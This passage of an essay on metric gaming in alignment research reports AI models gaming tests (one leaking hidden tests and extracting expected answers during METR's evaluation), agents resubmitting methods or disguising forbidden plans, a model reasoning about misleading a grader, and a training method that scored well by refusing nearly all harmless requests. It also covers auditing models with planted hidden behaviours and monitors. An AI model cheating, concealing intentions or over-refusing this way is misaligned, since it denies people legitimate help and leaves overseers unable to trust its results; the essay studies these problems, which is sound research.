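Marks is right about the logic, but a lot depends on the word "correctly", because people can agree on a number and stop arguing without being any better informed. Ngo's confidence in experiments has a similar weakness. An experiment can show a researcher that her prediction was right, but alignment researchers also disagree about which predictions matter.

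Marks and Ngo agree on more than Ngo's first comment suggests. Both think bad metrics do harm. Ngo also thinks some people should do engineering, by which he means work towards a target they can specify, though he doubts they will get far without a firm scientific foundation. Marks suspected that they still disagreed either about his particular metric or about whether anyone could yet formulate a good one. Experiments can help with the question about his metric.

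### Greenblatt's and Roger's doubts

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found the proposal reasonable but worried that the model organisms would differ too much from the systems he most fears. He pointed out that current models are bad at hiding their aims, so an auditor can often expose those aims just by testing how the models behave. He doesn't expect this to work on the most dangerous systems. An auditing game with today's models could therefore give high scores to methods that will fail on those systems. He also noted that a tool might help an AI auditor by saving it effort, but be of little use to a human who could try harder instead.

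Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, thinks that most of the difficulty and value lies in building good model organisms. He expects a given method to succeed against a particular model organism either nearly always or almost never. He would rather find organisms that defeat every existing method, and then a technique that clearly works on them, than see an agent's success rate rise from 50% to 60%. Progress might consist of different tricks for different kinds of flaws.

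If Roger is right, an average success rate can hide what researchers most need to know, namely which flaws each tool finds. Suppose one tool always exposes flattery but never a hidden loyalty, and another does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both flaws, each tool scores 50%. A third tool that finds each flaw half the time gets the same score. But an auditor using the two specialized tools together would find every instance of both flaws.

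Marks agreed that building the organisms is the hard part, but he still thought automated auditors were necessary. Without them, a researcher couldn't repeat the game during a project to see whether her method was improving. He also took small differences in the success rate more seriously than Roger did, though he wasn't sure the disagreement was important.

Marks had only one high-quality model organism for open-ended audits when he wrote. He estimated that it had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build, and that he could now make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3. Even at that rate, fourteen would take 21 to 42 person-months. He feared that if all the evidence came from model organisms, the field might develop methods that work only on them.

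### AuditBench

According to its list of alignment research, Anthropic released an open-source replication of the original model organism in December 2025. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, then used automated pipelines to produce a much larger testbed of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours (*AuditBench*, 2026). One model praises everything Anthropic's researchers show it but treats other users normally. Another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests.

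Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from example conversations of an assistant showing it, and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models to keep the behaviour secret, using a weaker or a stronger method. The weaker one gave a model evasive answers to imitate, and the stronger one also marked confessions as answers to avoid. Before this training, models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, according to the team's announcement of the testbed. After the stronger version, they confessed on about 2%.

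The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives success rates across all 56 models for the default agent, which could only chat, and for some of the tools Sheshadri and colleagues added.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
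|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal signals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

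The helper was another AI model that generated many varied prompts and returned all the results to the auditor. Without it, the auditor often failed to use a tool. In two thirds of the runs where the auditor could have asked the model to continue plain text, it never did. A tool's score therefore depends partly on the auditor's skill, as Greenblatt had warned.

The results for single behaviours support Roger's view. With Petri's transcripts, the auditor identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent. But it identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the default agent. On average, Petri looks slightly worse than no additional tool, though it helps find deference that ordinary chat usually misses.

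Interpretability tools did worse than they had in 2025. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the auditor did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. A commenter on the *AuditBench* announcement called this a meaningful reason to be less optimistic about interpretability for auditing. Another replied that the results are mainly evidence against the current tools, because researchers have explored only a small part of what interpretability could offer.

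Both Marks and Ngo could find support in these results. The testbed produced unfavourable results for a popular line of research, and a researcher can act on those more easily than on an argument between experts. But anyone who had chosen tools by the 2025 game would have favoured interpretability, and the test a year later would have led to a different choice. Because the two tests used different agents and flaws, they show that the ranking depends on the test, not that the tools got worse.

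### How the planting affects the score

The best tool in AuditBench owed much of its lead to the way the researchers had planted the flaws. The tool has a model continue plain text, with a helper, and its success rate was 86.6% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, a format that Sheshadri and colleagues note it suits. On models that had learned from conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger secrecy training. In this hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

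Something similar happened with the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. When the auditor had it write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as users in its training had. The auditor followed this clue and found the flaw in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. A flaw that arises by accident may not leave a clue like this.

AuditBench also measures a gap between two proxies. Full runs of the auditor are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with a cheaper test of whether a tool's output contained useful information about the flaw. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the auditor. In one case, a tool pointed to features connected with competitive programming in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The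 researchers found the gap by checking the cheaper test against the auditor's success rate, but they have no comparable way to check that success rate against success with real flaws.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 80 small models that another group had trained to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Planting the rule also damaged the models. Their chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and their reasoning scored only 46.7% for how natural it looked. One model could answer yes or no but gave no reason when an auditor asked for one.

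Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler method, training on pairs of better and worse answers. They then tried nine interpretability tools on both versions. Results from the logit lens, which shows the most likely next words partway through a model's computation, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A researcher who tested the logit lens only on the damaged models could have underrated it.

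However, more realistic organisms are not always easier to audit. In a new set of medical models, Wang and colleagues planted biases such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Among models with that bias, an interpretability tool found more of it in those with better medical knowledge. Among models biased towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, the tool found less of the bias in those with better chat quality. These correlations don't establish what caused the differences.

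Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model organism's general abilities and how natural its output is, as well as its planted flaw. They acknowledge that these checks are only proxies for realism, and that Goodhart's law may apply if people optimize for them. Marks's metric therefore needs a second metric to determine which organisms should count, and the second can fail in the same way.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

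Developers already use some of these methods on models with no planted flaw, and at least one agent that did well on planted behaviours has also found natural ones. The red-teaming agent from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* helped Anthropic assess Claude 4 before release. Through conversation, it found behaviours that nobody had planted, including what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state.

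The best evidence for an interpretability tool comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The tool turns a model's internal signals into ordinary sentences. Auditing agents with the tool did better than agents without it on a version of the original 2025 game. They could also succeed without access to the training data, which addresses one worry about the earlier result, because they didn't need to find the documents that gave the secret away.

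Anthropic also used the tool on real models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the tool's output suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. Following this lead, the researchers found training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the tool indicated that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about doing so.

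In the Russian case, people had already noticed the problem and the tool helped them explain it, which is useful but easier than discovering a flaw nobody suspects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the tool produces false statements about the text a model is reading at a substantial rate, so they look for repeated themes and check them by other means. Because these are selected cases, they don't show how often the tool misleads investigators.

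A more systematic test was less encouraging. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted in the models, changed the prompts to see what caused each one, and asked AI agents to predict the results of these changes. Agents with tools that read a model's internal signals did no better than agents that read only the transcript. The study, which Marks also co-authored, tested whether agents could explain a behaviour they had already seen, so a tool could fail here and still occasionally provide the clue that starts an investigation.

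A real audit must also avoid flagging sound models. AuditBench doesn't test this, because every model in it has a planted flaw and an auditor can make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth is right. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in its test. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But five models are a small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

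None of these studies ranked a set of tools on planted flaws and then checked whether the same ranking held for natural ones. In 2025, Marks suggested starting by testing auditors on models whose flaws came to light after release, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. An AI auditor's training data may include reports of a famous case, so a fairer test would record the auditor's findings before a model's release and compare them with what users later discover. That would take months for each model and would count only the flaws that users notice. A model that hid its aims from both the auditor and the public would pass, and this is the kind of model that worries Greenblatt most.

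## When AI systems optimize the research metric

A human researcher optimizes a metric only weakly. She may have time to test five training methods in a few months, and she usually knows what the score is meant to measure, so she will probably discard a method that raises the score by a trick. A team of five AI agents can test 150 methods in two days, and the agents may not understand what the score is meant to measure, or may understand and ignore it.

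The number of attempts would matter even if every agent were honest. Suppose all the methods are equally good, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of five scores will be about 3.5 points too high, and the best of 150 about 8. More attempts also make it more likely that one will exploit a weakness in the measure that nobody knew about.

### Three measurements of one model

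In June 2026, METR tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. The test consisted of software tasks rather than research, but the model found so many ways to game it that the result was mostly meaningless.

METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts as cheating any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or to use a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats such attempts:

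| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three rules is neutral. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative to METR.

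METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might have scored differently on a slightly different test.

METR could at least recognize the cheating, because software tasks come with rules and expected answers. Much alignment research has neither.

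### Research that experiments can't check

In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith considers whether people could safely hand alignment research over to AI. He means systems that can safely do all the intellectual work of this research at least as well as the best human experts. Making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and few.

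The plan could fail because the AI systems secretly pursue power and sabotage the research, or because people don't give the work enough time, data or money. Carlsmith also examines the possibility that people can't tell good alignment research from bad, which would be a problem even if the systems weren't plotting anything. A system might then cheat, tell reviewers what they want to hear, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge.

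People can evaluate research by its content or by the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, they can check the equations or ask who wrote it and how. Researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague was honestly trying to do good work. Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get for AI systems, so people would have to check the content more strictly.

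How strictly research can be evaluated depends on the kind of work. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" domains, a clear quantity, such as a model's error in predicting text, shows whether an attempt succeeded. Experimental science takes more judgement, since researchers have to decide what a result means and which experiment to do next. However, they can test rival interpretations with new experiments, and can sometimes check an argument with mathematics or formal logic.

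In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. In alignment, conceptual work includes describing how AI might cause a disaster, choosing an overall strategy, and criticizing proposals that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of evaluating such work, because their disagreements persist for so long.

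He would therefore automate experimental alignment research first and use it to improve the evaluation of everything else. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on *scalable oversight*, in which AI assistants help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build expert-level automated researchers without major conceptual advances, though he expects that reaching safe superintelligence will eventually require them.

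This plan assumes that evaluation methods that work where the answer is known will also work where it isn't. Carlsmith acknowledges that experiments are harder in fields like philosophy, where there is less agreement on what good work is. Conceptual questions also arise in research with a numerical metric. For example, an AI system that raises a model's honesty score hasn't shown that the test measures honesty.

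### Would AI research fool its reviewers?

Carlsmith took the idea of expert-level automated researchers from Jan Leike, who proposed in 2022 that people build a system to help develop better alignment techniques instead of trying to solve the alignment problem once and for all. Commenters on *A minimal viable product for alignment* disagreed about how much Goodhart effects threaten this plan.

John Wentworth objected that a system optimizing for proposals that look promising to a reviewer will also favour proposals that fool the reviewer. He concluded that evaluating research is then no easier than producing it. Paul Christiano thought it very unclear how serious the problem was. He contrasted mathematics, where people recognize good answers far more easily than they find them, with fields where everything depends on complicated judgements, and placed alignment somewhere in the middle.

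Wentworth replied that evaluation is easy only in fields with True Names, his term for definitions that still hold under heavy optimization, and that alignment has none for the things that matter. Christiano answered that people can recognize such a definition much more easily than they can invent one, though recognizing it may still be difficult.

One comment illustrates Wentworth's worry with numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of these would work. A system that picked at random among the promising ones would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking one that works, and making proposals look even better wouldn't help. A reply to a similar argument points out that the argument applies equally to human authors. People don't pick at random among persuasive documents, and a trained model wouldn't either, so the count is of little use until we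 know what the training favours.

The counterargument was that a human author can examine her own reasoning and trust the process as well as the result. An AI system might reason so differently from a person that it could fake a human line of argument more easily than follow one. Carlsmith raises a similar concern about judging AI research by its process.

According to one comment, fooling a reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work if the review is short, but good work soon becomes easier if the review is long and includes well-informed critics. Leike doubted that people could reject every bad proposal on their own, but he was more hopeful about people who have AI assistants to find the flaws.

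*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect more undetected errors in automated research than in human research. Optimization pressure will concentrate the agents' remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents with the same weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so having several of them check a result may catch few additional errors.

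### Ten failures that have benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested automated research on ten failures that already have numerical measures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and received a score.

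The score for each failure came from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap the method closed between the original model's result and a perfect one, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring one benchmark.

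The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the original model on it in all ten cases. The selected methods also outperformed the original models in nearly all conversations run by Petri, the automated auditing program, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

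Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had at most eight hours per idea and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability.

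Chen and colleagues decline to treat the AI and human results as directly comparable. Anthropic's summary of the study reports that on deception the AI closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the average human idea. These figures compare the AI's best methods with a typical person's. The AI's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

### How the study guarded against gaming

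Before each training run, one monitoring model read the agent's code to check that it didn't use benchmark data or copy a stronger model. Another compared the code with the agent's written description of its method. The agents never saw the benchmark questions. A later review of the agents' full records, including their reasoning, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39, a resubmission that scored higher by chance, reached the top three for the failure it targeted.

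Using several benchmarks probably mattered more than the monitors did. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had never been scored on, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, agents found that a model could score well by refusing more requests of every kind. In the most extreme case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Such methods were rejected only because the researchers had thought to include a separate check on refusals.

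The checks on general ability were looser. All ten selected methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check had so few test questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether methods with higher benchmark scores did better on Petri, which rates deception from 1 to 10, with lower scores safer. The original model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method cut the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner cut it only slightly further, to 2.1. These results resemble the cases in which stricter selection stops helping, but the researchers tested only four methods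 for each of the two failures and leave the question open.

They don't claim that their results extend to open-ended research, or that the improvements would persist after further training on other tasks. In an earlier experiment, agents cheated in ways the researchers hadn't foreseen. Anthropic concluded afterwards that the main bottleneck was moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. If so, automation leaves people to design the evaluations, which is the part of the work that depends most on knowing what they want.

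### The same model without a score to raise

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents two research questions from unpublished conference papers. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data reaching a model. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

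The agents did all the engineering without help, including debugging their computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They produced two complete papers, but the reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human researchers had first tried. They then abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

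Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents hadn't hidden or misrepresented their data, and they had dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. So the agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They consulted an AI reviewer that never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the problems that human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that was more lenient than the others.

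The AI reviewer kept rejecting bad papers, but this doesn't show that its verdicts would be a good reward for training better agents. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Training on its verdicts would also raise Wentworth's problem, because agents could learn what this particular reviewer accepts.

The same model did well when it received a score after every half-hour of training and badly when it had to decide what would answer the question. The lack of a score may not be the only reason for the difference, since the two studies also used different software and very different standards of success. Kirgis and colleagues examined only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and other software, they saw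 nearly all the same failures.

### Training on a measure or keeping it as a check

A developer with a good test of honesty can train models to pass it, or keep it out of training and use it only to check the finished models. Training on the test may make models more honest, but it may also teach dishonest models to pass.

Suppose that without such training, 50 of every 100 candidate models would be sound. The test passes 90% of sound models and 30% of flawed ones, and the developer keeps only models that pass. If he trains on the test, all the sound models pass, but so do 90% of the flawed ones. The outcome then depends on how many models the training really improves:

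| | Test held back | Trained on, small improvement | Trained on, large improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound models per 100 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Sound models that pass | 45 | 60 | 80 |
| Flawed models that pass | 15 | 36 | 18 |
| Share of passing models that are sound | 75% | 62.5% | 82% |

With these numbers, training on the test is better only if it leaves more than about 73 of every 100 models sound. The developer can't tell from the test itself whether it does, because he would see 96 passes after the small improvement and 98 after the large one. He needs a second test that he hasn't trained on. If he holds the first test back instead, he has to throw away 40 of every 100 models, which may be too many if each one is expensive to train.

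A held-back test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who changes the training method each time a model fails, and stops when one passes, is still optimizing for the test, only more slowly. Chen and colleagues had used their secret benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so for the final test they relied on Petri, which they had not used to select anything.

In a further experiment, however, Chen and colleagues made Petri the target. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours the best result had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. They rejected any method that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested, which removed one way to raise the score without improving behaviour. But because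 the search used Petri scores as its guide, the similar scores are weaker evidence that the two models are similarly well aligned than similar scores on a held-out test would be.

Developers can also avoid penalizing bad intentions in a model's written reasoning during training. METR approves of OpenAI doing this, because a penalty could teach a model to hide them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this. If a future model showed far less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks telling a better model from a more evasive one would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't get in an ordinary pre-release test.

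## Prizes and the search for a win condition

A funder who doesn't know which researchers will succeed can offer to pay whoever does. Oscar Delaney, in *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), calls this pull funding, as opposed to push funding, which pays before the work is done. Entrants want to know what will earn the money, so the funder has to state a win condition or appoint someone to recognize success.

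### What a prize needs

In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself along a desert course of about 140 miles. No vehicle got further than about 7 miles, so DARPA did not award the prize. A year later several vehicles finished a similar course, and a team from Stanford won $2 million.

DARPA's contest met the conditions under which Delaney expects prizes to work. The agency knew what it wanted before anyone could build it. Checking a solution was far easier than finding one, since the judges needed little more than a finish line and a clock. Nobody knew beforehand which team would win, so DARPA couldn't just hire that team.

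Alignment research easily meets the last condition but fails the first, because researchers disagree about what a solution would be. Wentworth and Christiano argued about whether it meets the second when they discussed how hard it is to evaluate alignment proposals.

A prize can cost as much as grants. Suppose twenty teams look equally promising and exactly one will solve the problem. Giving each team $50,000 costs $1 million. A $1 million prize costs the same and gives each team an expected $50,000, but nineteen teams will get nothing, and a team without savings can't afford to enter. The prize has an advantage if the teams know more about their own chances than the funder does, or if all of them might fail.

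Delaney also thinks that funders whose investments are growing fast should prefer to pay later. A reader replied that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the researchers do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher will value £1 million today as much as £2 million in a year.

Competition also gives teams a reason to hide their early results and failed attempts, so others waste time repeating them. Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for people who share what they have found.

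### Written rules or a panel of judges

If a sponsor offered $1 million for the first model to score 95% on an honesty test that penalizes only false statements, a team could win with a model that declines to answer nearly everything. When Chen and colleagues' agents found a similar trick with jailbreaks, the researchers could reject the method. A sponsor who has published a rule would find it harder to reject a winning entry, much like the officials in Texarkana, whose contractors had delivered exactly what the contract asked for.

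A panel of judges can refuse to reward a trick that nobody foresaw. But judging takes experts' time, and Delaney warns that entrants may learn to produce what the judges like. When Vladimir Slepnev's *Announcement* (2018) named the first winners of the AI Alignment Prize, a contest with very few written rules, a commenter recommended reading the winning entries in detail to learn what sort of work could succeed. This advice is sensible, and following it may teach a newcomer what good research looks like. But it may equally teach her what these judges enjoy reading, and the judges would find it hard to tell which she had learned.

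Some people prefer vague criteria for this reason. In a discussion of the second round's results, one commenter cited Goodhart effects in opposing any explicit rules beyond those needed to settle practical matters. Vagueness makes a contest harder to game, but gives outsiders less reason to trust the result or to spend months on an entry.

### Three contests for ideas about alignment

Three contests between 2017 and 2023 asked for ideas about alignment, and each defined winning differently.

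| Contest | What counted as winning | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | Being among the best work of the round, in the organizers' opinion | 40, 37, 12 and 10 in successive rounds | 17 prizes, $60,000 |
| Prize for eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | Surviving every counterexample the organizers had described | 197 | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, $274,000 |
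| AI Alignment Awards, results in 2023 | Making progress on one of two set problems, in the judges' opinion | 118 | 7 prizes and 5 honourable mentions, about $66,000 |

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev (2017) announced the AI Alignment Prize for published work that advanced understanding of alignment. They said they would judge entries subjectively and that Paul Christiano, who was funding the prize, would make the final decision. The response exceeded their hopes by so much that they tripled the first round's prize money to $15,000.

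Scott Garrabrant won the first prize for *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which set out the four mechanisms he and Manheim later described in their paper. Garrabrant commented that about a fifth of the post had sat in his drafts for months and he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. For the next round, he asked the judges to choose among his four best candidates, because readers had voted most for the ones he thought least important.

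Participation then fell, though the drop looks larger than it was because the second-round figure of 37 counts entries, and one person could submit several. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported entries from 12 participants in the third round. In response, they more than doubled the length of the next round and asked each person for a single entry. They received ten entries.

The organizers closed the contest after that fourth round. In the comments on their final *Announcement*, one of them said that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was a stronger incentive, but a prize that draws fewer entries each round also loses prestige. Some readers said the winners' work had looked too polished to compete with. Others felt the money was going to people who would have done the same work anyway.

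This last complaint had come up earlier, when a 67-page paper already under way at the start of the second round won first prize. Christiano replied that he wanted a world in which good alignment work reliably gets money. He argued that if the judges paid only for work the prize had caused, every winner would have to make it look as if the prize had caused theirs. The prize did make a difference in at least one other case. The winner of the third round said that without it she would have written her research agenda much later, or not at all, because she usually published only theorems.

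The contest paid for useful work, but its results can't show how far the field had advanced. When judges reward the best entries in a round, somebody will usually win even if nobody has made much progress. DARPA's rule, by contrast, allowed every team to fail, as they all did in 2004.

### Surviving the known counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center held a contest on getting models to report what they know, and set a bar that didn't depend on the other entries. *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the counterexamples that had defeated earlier ideas. A training strategy that handled all of them would win $5,000, even if the organizers could immediately think of a new counterexample, and a particularly promising one could win up to $50,000. The organizers might publish new counterexamples prompted by an entry, and later entries would then have to handle those too.

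The rule depended on what counted as a new counterexample. Some entrants noticed that a human simulator answers as a viewer would, so it gives the same answer whenever two videos look alike. An honest reporter would give different answers if the diamond was safe in one case and stolen in the other, so these entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers varied more. According to *ELK prize results*, a dishonest reporter could satisfy this by picking at random among the stories that fit the video. The organizers had already listed that counterexample, so the best of these entries received only an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

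Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI work out the first model's internal state. The reporter could also earn this reward without answering truthfully, by encoding information in its choice of words. The organizers did not think an entry deserved a prize if this easy objection defeated it, but some entrants had blocked the objection by removing differences in wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. To defeat these versions, the organizers had to assume that the reporter could encode the information in its choice among many consistent stories, for example through details of the scene that no camera recorded. These entries won prizes because the organizers considered that a substantial further assumption.

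Sam Marks, who later proposed the metric for alignment auditing, won a prize for the idea that a reporter's answers should change gradually. A thief might, for example, raise a screen in front of the camera and use it to show a film of the diamond. If he raises the screen twice as fast in each attempt, it eventually goes up between two frames, and the camera doesn't record the movement. Very little in the room differs between the last two attempts, so an honest reporter gives nearly the same answer for both, while a human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe". Marks proposed penalizing such jumps. The organizers replied that a model might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then change the model very little but the meaning of the sentence a great deal, so an honest reporter's answer would jump too.

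The organizers had a counterexample for every strategy they described, so they had not received a solution, but their rules still allowed them to award 32 prizes. A prize showed that an entry had escaped the existing objections, not that it was close to an answer. The rule also relied on the judges' discretion, and they admitted to many fuzzy judgement calls and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. For the first half, *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals received by 14 January and $70,000 in awards.

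The organizers had already considered the approaches in most entries, and they were surprised by how similar the proposals were. The obvious ideas may have been running out, but all the entrants had also studied the same long report, which could have led them to similar ideas.

If the contest's purpose was to find people, it may have worked well without producing a solution. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* states that the contest existed mostly to find researchers the centre might hire, and the organizers said that helping people understand the problem was a major aim. Someone who can get around nine published objections has shown an ability the centre needed, even if there is a tenth objection.

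### Theorems about an ill-defined problem

AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in an unfamiliar situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was how to design an agent that lets people shut it down.

Its organizers agreed that precise criteria and a varied panel are preferable, all else equal. But they thought researchers had not yet operationalized many core problems, including these two, well enough for precise grading. So they instead used two rounds of blind judging, first by students and then by senior researchers. One critic worried that established machine-learning researchers would be suspicious of large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle.

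The winning entries included two sets of results that anyone who knows the mathematics can check. Elliott Thornley won the largest award, $16,000, for a paper with two theorems about shutdown. Roughly, they imply that under certain conditions, a more useful agent will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown in more situations. He also proposed a way to train agents that do not satisfy one of those conditions.

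Maximilian Snyder proved that two attractive requirements for an agent conflict:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher average value.
- If one action is better than another both when shutdown occurs and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, whatever the chance of shutdown.

The second requirement is meant to stop the agent from paying to influence whether it is shut down. Four actions are enough to show the conflict:

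| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2.0 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| C | 10% | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| D | 90% | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The agent must prefer A to B, because A is better in both cases. It must prefer B to C, because C has the same chance of shutdown and a lower average. By the same two rules, it must prefer C to D, and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can satisfy both requirements.

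A reader can check this result in a few minutes without defining alignment or deciding how a good agent should treat shutdown. Whether it brings anyone closer to a safe agent is still a matter of judgement. Nate Soares, who judged it, expected it to be useful for analysing proposals, because anyone with a solution would have to say which requirement their solution gives up.

For less mathematical entries, the judges often rewarded understanding over a workable idea, which would have been hard to do with a written rule. John Wentworth wrote that one $11,000 winner's proposal wasn't particularly promising, as its author recognized, but showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem.

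### Paying for tests instead of solutions

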